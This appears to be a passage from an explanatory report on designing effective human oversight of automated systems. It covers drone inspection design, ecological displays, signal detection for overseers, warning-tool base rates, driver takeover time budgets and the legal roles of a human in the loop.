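The problem is in the second row. The drone's sensor misses some thin wires, so the drone would benefit from help, but the pilot can't detect them either because the camera is facing the insulator. The manual therefore relies on the pilot at a step where the pilot cannot see what the job requires. Taking over by hand would be no better, since the pilot's cell as performer is also red. An analyst who had written "avoid wires" on a single line would probably have coloured the pilot's support yellow, because the pilot judges gaps well and has a stop button. Putting detecting, judging and stopping on separate lines shows that the pilot can judge and stop but not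 detect.

The pilot therefore needs a view in the direction of travel. A second camera would be better for this than a three-dimensional map drawn from the drone's sensor data, because the map would omit any wire that the sensor missed. The display could also show the planned path before the drone moves, so that the pilot knows where to look, and let the pilot pause the drone or shift the path.

The designers would then have to recheck the table. One pilot now has two video feeds to watch, and it may be better for the drone to finish its photographs before it moves. If thin wires are nearly invisible on video as well, the pilot's cell should stay red, and the company will need a better sensor or a wider safety distance.

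The colours show who can do what, but not how much harm a failure would cause. A blurred photograph and a collision could both come from yellow cells, so a regulator would need to analyse the consequences separately to decide which matters.

### Evidence from a robotics competition

Johnson and colleagues tried the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a spigot and drive a car. DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second and scored teams partly on how little data they sent, to encourage them to make the robot autonomous. Johnson's team accepted a worse data score to keep the operator involved. The team came first with 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

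The team's work on the hose task shows how the method can improve a design. The team first tried to automate the grasp completely by recording a successful sequence of actions and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip, and automatic playback gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and see each action in advance, but any failure meant abandoning the sequence and recording a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

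In the competition, the team ran 50 of these sequences during the hose tasks. Half needed some intervention, and eight failed even with the operator's help. The team recovered from all eight by trying again or using another approach.

Operators gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. They gave the other 1% through a clumsier control for individual joints, but without it the team would have failed three of its five hose runs. A company that looked only at how often people used each control might well have removed the joint control.

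This is good evidence that a system built around an operator can beat more autonomous rivals, at least with the robots of 2013. It is weaker evidence for the table, because the method's inventors were on the winning team, nobody built the same system without the method for comparison, and the team also worked hard to make the robot walk reliably. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features unaided. They claim instead that others can repeat the method and check the results against its criteria.

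Drake et al. used interdependence analysis to derive requirements for a mission shared by a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground control station. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, bases its screens for supervising robots on Coactive Design. Adoption alone doesn't show that the resulting systems are safer.

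The method takes considerable work. Before they can start, analysts need a task analysis and detailed knowledge of what each party can do in the expected conditions. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett says an interdependent system is harder to design than an independent one.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extended the table to cover whether each party is willing to do a task and whether outside factors, such as the law, allow it. Their first version had 24 cells for every task, and the people who tried it found it overwhelming. The researchers shortened it and gave it to five experts, who had twenty minutes to analyse a firefighter and a robot searching a burning building.

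Four of the five experts thought the table would help with planning. But they struggled with its definitions, especially of who was doing a task. For example, it was unclear whether a firefighter steering the robot by remote control was performing the task, supporting the robot or sharing the task with it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest dividing such tasks into deciding on a movement and physically making it, which would help but make the table longer. One expert also doubted that the table would suit situations that change quickly.

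Coactive Design includes the idea that a robot should be a "teammate". Klein et al. (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, describe objections that such language can hide the human labour behind AI systems or give machines credit that belongs to people. A designer can use the table without taking a side, because the pilot needs to see the wire whether or not the drone is a teammate.

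### Displays for events nobody foresaw

An interdependence table covers only tasks that someone has thought of. Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, is meant for situations that nobody anticipated. Its analysts map the constraints on the work, such as physical laws, the limits of the equipment and the purposes of the organisation. Operators can then find their own way within those constraints when an unexpected event rules out the planned steps.

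A full analysis has five parts:

1. Work domain analysis covers what the system is for, what it consists of and how the two connect.
2. Control task analysis covers what has to happen for the system to achieve its purposes.
3. Strategies analysis covers the different ways of doing each task.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers how people and machines share the work.
5. Worker competencies analysis covers the skills and knowledge that people need.

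The first part usually produces a layered diagram, with purposes at the top and physical objects at the bottom. The layer above an item explains why it is there, and the layer below explains how it works. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan teach the method in *Work Domain Analysis* using a home as the example. A boiler might sit near the bottom, heating in the middle and the residents' comfort at the top.

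Ecological interface design turns such an analysis into a display. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, based it on three levels at which people control a system. At the skill level, people act almost automatically, like a driver keeping to a lane. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a known response. At the knowledge level, they reason from an understanding of how the system works, which is slow and tiring but may be the only option in a new situation. A good display supports all three levels without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task requires.

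Control rooms traditionally had one indicator for each sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen consider this inadequate because operators cannot directly observe the properties that matter most for their goals. Suppose 10 kilograms of water flow into a tank every second, 8 flow out through the outlet pipe, and the level stays the same. Each reading may be normal on its own, but together they mean that 2 kilograms a second are going somewhere else or that one of the sensors is wrong.

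An operator reading a tank's inflow, outflow and level from three separate gauges has to do mental arithmetic to notice that the numbers don't add up. An ecological display might draw the two flows and the change in level as one shape, which becomes lopsided when they don't match. The designer does not have to foresee where a leak will be, because every leak upsets the same balance. The operator still has to work out whether the fault is in the tank or in a sensor, but knows there is a fault to look for.

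In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. They compared the displays with "mimic" displays, which are laid out like a diagram of the plant. The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring for unanticipated events, but made no difference on other types of task.

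The same research programme found a similar pattern for situation awareness. Ecological displays helped in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, where operators had no procedures to rely on, but not in scenarios with procedures. It therefore makes sense to use them alongside displays organised around known tasks.

These results deserve more weight than most in this field because the participants were professionals in a realistic setting. However, the displays covered only one part of one type of reactor, and six crews tested them. A regulator could take the findings as support for ecological displays in control rooms, but they are little evidence of how such displays would work elsewhere.

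The approach may also suit some work better than others. Power stations obey conservation of mass and energy, which gives designers fixed relationships to display. An official who reviews automated benefit refusals works under laws and budgets, but no simple balance would reveal that the software had misread a claimant's income.

The other difficulty is cost. Rasmussen himself, with Pejtersen and Schmidt, warned that this kind of design required a "lengthy and costly" analysis of the work. Few published accounts document all five parts in a real project. Many organisations would probably do better to start with a work domain analysis of the one or two functions where an unforeseen event would do the most damage.

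### How much should the machine reveal?

An ecological display shows the state of the plant or vehicle. When software also makes plans and recommendations, the operator may need to know some of its reasoning. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency for such software, which they call an "agent". The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness. They might look like this for the drone at the tower.

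| Level | What the agent shows | Message on the pilot's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing and what its goal is | Moving to the east side of the tower |
| 2 | Why | West side is too close to a second line |
| 3 | What it expects, and how certain this is | Battery at 35% on completion, or 25% if the wind rises |

These levels of information are independent of the level of automation. A fully autonomous drone could still show all three.

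Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the levels in 2016 with people who directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants performed better as the display added reasons and then predictions. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

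Earlier experiments had been less encouraging: people made better decisions but had more work and responded more slowly. Julia Wright and colleagues found another possible drawback in an experiment where an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. Showing the agent's reason made people less likely to accept its recommendations uncritically. But the uncritical acceptance returned when the display also showed how old the agent's information was. The additional detail may have been too ambiguous to be useful.

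The levels take much less work to apply than a cognitive work analysis. The designer has to decide what information to show for each kind of decision, and the software has to be able to supply it. Supplying it may be hard for AI models, because their stated reasons do not always match how they reached an answer.

The experiments may not reflect everyday use. Their agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave people good reason to read its explanations. People may stop reading them when an agent is more reliable, as Endsley's automation conundrum would suggest. More trust is a benefit only if the agent deserves it, so designers should measure whether people reject bad recommendations as well as how they feel about the agent.

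### Turning ideas into requirements

A company cannot put sensible advice like "the pilot should be able to follow what the drone is doing" in a contract, or check whether a supplier has complied with it. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this problem in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. They work for the US Air Force and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They thought developers had plenty of published guidance on human-machine teams but rarely used it for real systems.

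They collected general requirements from the research literature and sorted them into ten themes. Three of these, observability, predictability and directability, also appear in Coactive Design. Others include directing people's attention to what matters, helping them compare possible solutions, adapting to the unexpected, and "calibrated trust", which means people know when to rely on the machine and when to watch it more closely. The last theme is the design process.

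Analysts then adapt the general requirements to a particular system. They interview people who do the job, sort the interview notes by theme and write specific requirements. They don't have to use every theme. For a planning tool intended for army battalion staff, the MITRE team concentrated on six of the ten.

For the power line drone, some of the results might look like this. The requirements and tests are again invented.

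| Theme | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The display shows live video of the space into which the drone is moving | Hang wires beside a mock tower and count how many the pilots report before the drone gets too close |
| Predictability | The display shows the planned path before each sideways move | Pause a simulation and ask pilots to mark where the drone will go next |
| Directability | The pilot can stop the drone or shift its path without leaving the inspection screen | Ask pilots to do both while they are checking photographs |
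| Adaptability | The video keeps working if the wire detector fails | Switch the detector off during a flight |
| Calibrated trust | The display warns the pilot when conditions make the wire detector less reliable | Compare how many missed wires pilots catch with and without the warning |

Someone still has to set the pass marks, including how early a pilot must report a wire to have time to act. The first test measures what pilots notice, which matters because a test that only checked whether the second camera worked could pass a picture too small or too dark to be useful.

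McDermott and colleagues recommend interviews of about 90 minutes with at least three to five people in each role. A system used by a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would therefore need at least nine interviews, or about thirteen and a half hours, before the analysis begins. Their guide is for specialists who already have experience with such interviews, and many companies have no such specialists.

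SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from European aviation, offers a method for people with little or no training in human factors. Users describe the existing system and its tasks, design how the person and the new automation will work together, and then assess the risks of the proposal. The method aims for "80% of the results for 20% of the cost", a figure inspired by a rule of thumb. The project recommends more complete methods for organisations with more expertise, and warns that this one will not ensure aviation safety without attention to technology and organisation. The method seems a reasonable way to find obvious gaps, such as a camera that faces the wrong way, but not to rule out others.

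Even a system that meets all its requirements may perform worse with a person than without one. Klein et al. cite research that found people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination was more likely to help when people could rely on the AI appropriately. The electricity company should therefore also fly the drone past the test wires with no pilot watching. If it hits no more wires than it does with a pilot watching, the second camera has not made the pilot useful for preventing collisions, however well the pilot can follow what the drone is doing.

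## What a person needs in order to intervene in time

A drone pilot who can see a wire clearly still has to stop the drone before it reaches the wire. To do that, the pilot must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The intervention fails if any of these four steps fails, or if together they take too long.

### How each step fails

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain. The tool marks suspicious areas, gives a probability of bleeding and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list. Suppose one night it misses a bleed, so the scan stays near the bottom of the list.

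| Step | What the radiologist has to do | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that the scan doesn't match the tool's result | Nobody opens the scan for hours, because the tool ranked it as routine |
| Understanding | Recognise the bright patch as blood | The radiologist takes it for a harmless calcium deposit |
| Deciding | Overrule the tool and treat the case as urgent | The radiologist suspects a bleed but defers to a tool that is usually right |
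| Acting | Correct the report and reach the surgeons | Nobody answers the surgeons' phone |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A course on recognising small bleeds would help radiologists understand a scan, but only if someone opens it. An early failure can also hide a later one. If the radiologist never sees the bleed, nobody calls the surgeons that night, so the hospital doesn't discover that their phone goes unanswered.

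Gaube and colleagues split the steps further. The relevant information first has to be visible to the overseer, who then has to detect it and interpret it correctly. To act, the overseer needs permission and skill, and the action has to be available and practical at that moment.

The steps can also merge. A worker who sees a factory robot about to hit a colleague may slam the stop button by reflex, without a separate decision. Practice can shorten the sequence for emergencies that people can rehearse, but a missed bleed needs judgement each time.

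### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what has to be true of a person for their oversight to work. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
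- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what they could do and what would happen if they did it.
- Self-control: they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do what the role requires.

The causal power a person needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing software that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everybody ignores by default. They count an unattractive option, such as halting an entire production line, as real. That definition is fair, but a regulator should still worry about a stop button so disruptive that nobody will press it.

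Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge. The radiologist needs to know that the tool performs badly on blurred scans, but doesn't need to understand its code.

People can lose self-control because of obvious problems such as severe lack of sleep, or because a job is so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

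An overseer can have the wrong intentions without any malice. A hiring manager, for example, may have to correct unfair scores from an AI system and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people with lower scores. An employer can create a similar problem by requiring a written report every time someone overrules the system. An overseer who can't easily explain their doubts may then let a wrong output stand.

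According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. It follows that an overseer who lacks one of them isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if oversight is their job. The law may take a different view. Similarly, in *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone's crash than those who had one.

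In their definition, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory and an admissions office need different amounts. The four conditions are therefore useful for finding out what an overseer is missing, but they can't be used to decide whether an overseer has enough. Time isn't one of the conditions, but too little of it undermines them. An overseer with a few seconds can't learn enough, and an override that is available for a split second gives hardly any power.

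### Who watches what

One person is unlikely to meet all four conditions for every kind of error. The radiologist can correct tonight's report but can't retrain the AI. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe oversight as the work of several people with different powers.

One framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and can intervene in it, along with their own tools and organisation. The layers describe roles, so one person can be in both. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to help read a scan works in the task layer, but also acts as an overseer when rejecting one of the tool's findings.

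The oversight layer usually has at least three parts. In the hospital, they look like this.

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The tool's output for one patient | Overrule it, ask for a second opinion, alert the surgeons |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Patterns across many patients, such as how often radiologists overrule the tool | Retrain the tool, limit it to certain patients or suspend it |
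| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits and reports of harm | Order changes, restrict the tool or withdraw its certificate |

Each group goes through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, though a radiologist may complete it in a minute and a regulator in a year. The groups also depend on one another. If the tool keeps mistaking calcium for blood, a radiologist can correct each report and tell the safety staff, who look for a pattern. A committee can stop the tool's use for the affected patients, and the clinical lead informs the company that sells it.

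Systemic oversight matters because a person who sees one case at a time will struggle to notice a gradual decline. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability could drop by 5% or 10% without warning. Drops this small are hard to detect. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 cases, but could make 13 or 14 just by chance. At 85%, it makes about 15. A user would need a long record to tell the difference, and would also have to recognise each error. A safety officer with thousands of logged cases could easily see the drop, if someone had checked the results.

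Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims of oversight, which they consider increasingly demanding. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, as when the hospital's server goes down and radiologists have to read every scan unaided. In error detection, the overseer has to spot the wrong output while the AI keeps working and gives no sign of trouble. Synergy requires the overseer to correct the AI's errors and leave its correct outputs alone, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

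A hospital that wants "human oversight" should say which of these it means, because success at one is little evidence of success at another. Radiologists who can read every scan unaided may still miss the tool's mistakes when using it. The order of difficulty doesn't hold everywhere. Taking over a car at motorway speed may well be harder than finding a mistake in a marked exam.

To test the framework, the researchers turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But members of the team filled in the templates themselves, and they didn't measure whether doing so improved oversight.

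### Telling errors from correct outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating the overseer's job as signal detection, a well-developed theory of judgements based on uncertain evidence. The "signal" is an error in the AI's output, and there are four possible results.

| | The AI is wrong | The AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer objects | Hit | False alarm |
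| The overseer accepts | Miss | Correct rejection |

Two things determine how often each one happens. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how much evidence the overseer wants before objecting, which amounts to a threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, suppose that Anna objects to 84% of the AI's wrong outputs and 16% of its right ones. Her d′ is about 1 − (−1), or 2. Ben objects to only 50% of the wrong outputs, but also to just 2.3% of the right ones. His d′ is 0 − (−2), which is also 2. Anna catches many more errors, yet Ben is equally good at telling right from wrong. He just wants more evidence before he objects.

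If Ben's manager tells him to be more careful, he may lower his threshold and catch as many errors as Anna, but he will also reject as many good outputs as she does. To catch more errors without rejecting more good outputs, he needs greater sensitivity, which might come from clearer images, more expertise or a better display. The rule about writing a report for every objection raises the threshold, so more errors get through.

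The best threshold for intervening depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A second look at a healthy patient's scan takes a few minutes, while a missed bleed can kill, so radiologists should object on fairly weak evidence. The threshold should be higher where an unnecessary intervention is itself dangerous, such as braking hard on a motorway.

Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to unfair outputs. Someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which objections are hits. Detection also depends on what evidence an overseer can see. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI system scores recorded interviews, and poor sound leads to bad transcripts, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English. The hiring manager may be unable to tell from a score that it is too low. A warning about the sound quality would give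 the manager evidence that the score might be wrong.

### Why most warnings can be false

Designers often try to help overseers by adding a tool that warns them about likely errors. Suppose the hospital buys one. The AI misreads 1 scan in 1,000, and the warning tool catches 95% of these misreadings but also flags 5% of the scans that the AI read correctly. Out of 100,000 scans:

- The AI misreads 100. The tool flags 95 of them and misses 5.
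- The AI reads 99,900 correctly. The tool flags 4,995 of these anyway.
- The radiologists receive 5,090 warnings, and 95 of them are real.

So about 2% of the warnings are real (95 ÷ 5,090 = 1.9%), even though the tool is very good by most standards, with a d′ of about 3.3. The share is this low because of the base rate, meaning how common errors are. Correct readings outnumber misreadings by 999 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of them far outnumber the warnings about real misreadings.

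In a department that reads 200 scans a day, this means about ten warnings a day and a real one roughly every five days. A radiologist who dismissed them all without looking would be right 98% of the time. People who check dozens of warnings and find nothing will start to check faster, or later, or not at all. They need stronger evidence before they take a warning seriously, and they dismiss the real one as quickly as the others.

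The tool also affects how radiologists read the scans it doesn't flag. Of those 94,910 scans, 5 are misread, or about 1 in 19,000. The department would come across one about every three months, which gives radiologists very little reason to doubt an unflagged result. This is another example of Endsley's automation conundrum. Sterz and colleagues also cite research on "learned carelessness", which develops when inattention has no bad consequences for a while.

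The hospital could make the tool less sensitive to weak evidence. The results below assume that the tool can still tell errors from correct readings equally well, and that the evidence for errors and the evidence for correct readings follow bell curves of the same width.

| Correct readings flagged | Misreadings caught, out of 100 | False warnings | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
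| 1% | 83 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

The warnings become much more believable, but the tool now misses 42 errors instead of 5. No setting avoids this trade-off. To keep catching 95% of errors and have half of the warnings be real, the hospital would need a tool that produces about a fiftieth as many false alarms.

Using the tool where errors are common may work better. AI tools for head scans do badly when the patient has moved or recently had an operation. If the AI misreads 1 in 50 of those scans, 28% of the warnings from the original warning tool, at its original setting, would be real. Knowing where a system tends to fail can therefore help direct an overseer's attention more than a more sophisticated alarm would.

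A tool can be worth using even when few of its warnings are real. If about 2% are real, radiologists check about 54 scans for each error they find. At two minutes per check, catching one misreading takes a little under two hours, which many hospitals would think worthwhile. But the checks won't happen unless hospitals give radiologists that time.

### Handover as a time budget

Handovers usually have a deadline, and the time available has to cover all four steps, with some left over for mistakes. Cars are the best-studied example. In "conditionally automated" driving, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must take over when asked.

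UN Regulation 157 sets rules for one such system, which keeps a car in its lane. Under the text published by MarkLines, the driver can override the system at any time. When the car asks the driver to take over, any screen the driver was using for something else must switch off. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop itself. It has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this "minimal risk manoeuvre", unless it has a severe failure, in which case it can start at once. For events the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never responds.

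That last rule is sensible because it keeps the car from depending entirely on the driver. The car still depends on them to some extent, since a car stopped on a motorway is also a hazard.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). In ten seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. The driver still has the same amount of time, so the car has to detect problems from much further away.

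*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input by a turn of the steering wheel of more than 2 degrees or a press on the brake pedal of more than 10%. In one set of 520 cases cited in the review, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, so allowing ten seconds seems generous.

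However, the mean takeover times in that set ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times are also skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers that an average doesn't show. Drivers tend to take longer if they were absorbed in a demanding task. Some studies found that older drivers were slower, and others found no difference.

Drivers also need time to regain control after their first input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured reaction and control times separately in a driving simulator. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react by pressing a button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car, for a total of 7.01 seconds. In one of the 540 takeovers, regaining control took 21.2 seconds.

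Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds for the whole takeover. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers have poor situation awareness with this limit, and that it may be too short for most people on real roads. The studies they compared recommend from 5 to 15 seconds.

Liang and colleagues propose a simple formula:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

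The buffer is the time the driver has left, after the first input, to steady the car and avoid the hazard. Calculated from the recommended budgets, it averaged 6 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver has started to steer. The total is 8.65 seconds. The regulation's ten seconds therefore seem reasonable for a typical driver in a typical situation, but they leave less than a second and a half extra for anyone who needs longer.

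More time isn't always better. If the request to take over comes very early, the driver may look up, see an empty road and take it for a false alarm. One study found that seven seconds' notice was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adjust the notice they give, by predicting how long this driver will need in this traffic and adding a buffer, though they say the idea needs more research. The prediction would have to be especially accurate for slow drivers, because an error there does the most harm.

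Speed is also a poor measure of how well a driver takes over. *Highly automated driving* studied who avoids a collision after a takeover and found that the best predictor was working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Hand-eye coordination and driving experience came next. If that is right, a takeover request that shows where the danger is could be more useful than a louder one, because the driver would have less to work out and remember.

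Much of this evidence comes from simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, each company's mean takeover time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, monitor the vehicles in use and record data. The Council of the EU had listed Regulation 157 for amendment at the same meeting, so the new rules seem intended to apply alongside it.

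A person can still have a role in a fully autonomous system. A British proposal from the drafting stage, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), refers to a type of system that can transfer control to a "fallback user", for instance when a police officer gives the car instructions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA wants this person's role to be clear and the same across regulations. It also argues that users shouldn't become responsible while the system is driving.

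### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers what they wanted, whereas most research on oversight measures what people do. They held four workshops, each with three people who had marked university work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers.

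That allows less than 15 seconds per answer. Even so, most participants began by marking everything again themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. Later they found better approaches, such as checking extreme grades or students who had only just failed.

The groups then discussed what would have helped and designed screens on paper. They had four main requests.

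The participants wanted to know what their job was. The answers looked like an ordinary exam, so they went back to marking them. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would have encouraged marking every answer again. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

Participants wanted to understand the AI through confidence scores, explanations or highlighted passages in the students' answers. One participant thought knowing more about the system would have made it easier to move from marking to overseeing.

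They wanted their work to matter. One suggested starting with the AI's least certain grades, "where they need me most". Others wanted to protect students from failing because of a mistake, or to add encouraging comments.

Finally, the markers wanted company. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other markers. Another wanted the AI to appear as a penguin that danced when a student did well.

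Faas and colleagues combined these requests with a psychological model of what makes work satisfying to produce twelve points for designers to consider. Some of them conflict. For example, a friendly, humanlike AI might make the job less lonely but also make people trust its grades too much.

The requests about the job itself seem the most useful, since they require few resources and address a problem that appeared in all four groups. Sorting by confidence is riskier because it works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. An overseer who always starts with the least confident grades may never reach a confident mistake. Checking a few confident grades at random would show whether the confidence scores are reliable.

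In the workshops, one participant also felt bad about taking points away from students, and another argued that too many points do a student no harm. Both would probably need more evidence to lower a generous grade than to raise a harsh one. That may be a good policy, but nobody had chosen it. The university should decide openly whether to adopt it, because otherwise the final grades will depend on which overseer checks them.

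The study had only twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, and none of them was overseeing a car or a patient's care. The screens they designed were also never built. Leaving out the accept button might help overseers concentrate on the grades most likely to be wrong, or it might just lead them to read fewer answers. Testing this would require building versions with and without the button and counting the wrong grades that get through in each.

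## Laws that require human oversight

Many laws require a person to oversee an automated system without explaining what that person should achieve, or whether anyone could achieve it. This leaves overseers wondering what their job is, like the markers who checked an AI's grades.

### The MABA-MABA trap

A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm is biased or inflexible may require a person to take part in each decision, reasoning that people have better judgement. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname for the Fitts list. The lawmaker expects to combine the strengths of the person and the machine, but may end up with the weaknesses of both, such as a person who slows down a fast system and still lets its errors through.

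Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, accused those who didn't reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without anyone at the agency being involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

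Out of 1,000 accusations, that means 930 would be false without a reviewer and 440 with one. The reviewers may not have caused the whole difference, because they may have seen different kinds of cases. Even if they did, an agency that only added reviewers would still make false accusations almost as often as true ones. It would also need better software or better evidence for its reviewers.

Adding a person to an automated system also provides someone to blame. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this turned off several safeguards. The crew then accidentally transferred the steering to another station. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised what had happened. The Navy charged the captain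 with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should first decide what role the person in the loop should serve. They distinguish nine roles, and one person can have several of them.

| Role | Why the person is there | What the person needs |
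|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Evidence that a result is wrong and the power to change it |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Warning, time, practised skill and working controls |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | To treat the people affected with respect | Time to listen to them and freedom to respond |
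| Accountability | To answer for the outcome | Enough power, information and time to be fairly held responsible |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk | Only to be present |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A step that nobody can skip, and no pressure to hurry |
| "Warm body" | To keep a human job | Only to be employed |
| Interface | To help others use the system | Knowledge of the system and of the people it serves |

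Crootof and colleagues directly discuss what the corrective and justificatory roles need, and the needs of the other roles can be inferred from how they describe those roles. For example, an official who corrects benefit refusals needs an override button. One who explains them doesn't, but must be able to see which income figure the software used.

Some corrections depend on facts the software doesn't have. A program may estimate the risk of an operation as if the patient could have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one has to adjust the estimate.

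Permission to overrule a system may also be of little use if people fear the consequences. Many US states require doctors to check a computer program before they prescribe opioids. The company that produces the program's risk score says the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so doctors have a strong reason to follow the score even when they think it is wrong. They need some assurance that a reasonable decision won't end their career, which an override button would not give them.

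A regulator can't tell whether the person overseeing an algorithm is succeeding without knowing what role that person is meant to play. A judge might predict reoffending less accurately than an algorithm and still be worth keeping, because people facing prison deserve to have another person decide. People may also disguise one role as another. For example, a profession that wants to protect its jobs can argue that its members catch errors, but that argument weakens if the algorithm improves.

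Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who don't want to choose the human's role require companies to state it. Companies that defend their choice well could receive less scrutiny, and those that refuse to state a role could face fines. This would help with most roles, but companies are unlikely to admit that they employ someone to take the blame.

### Can people do what the policies ask?

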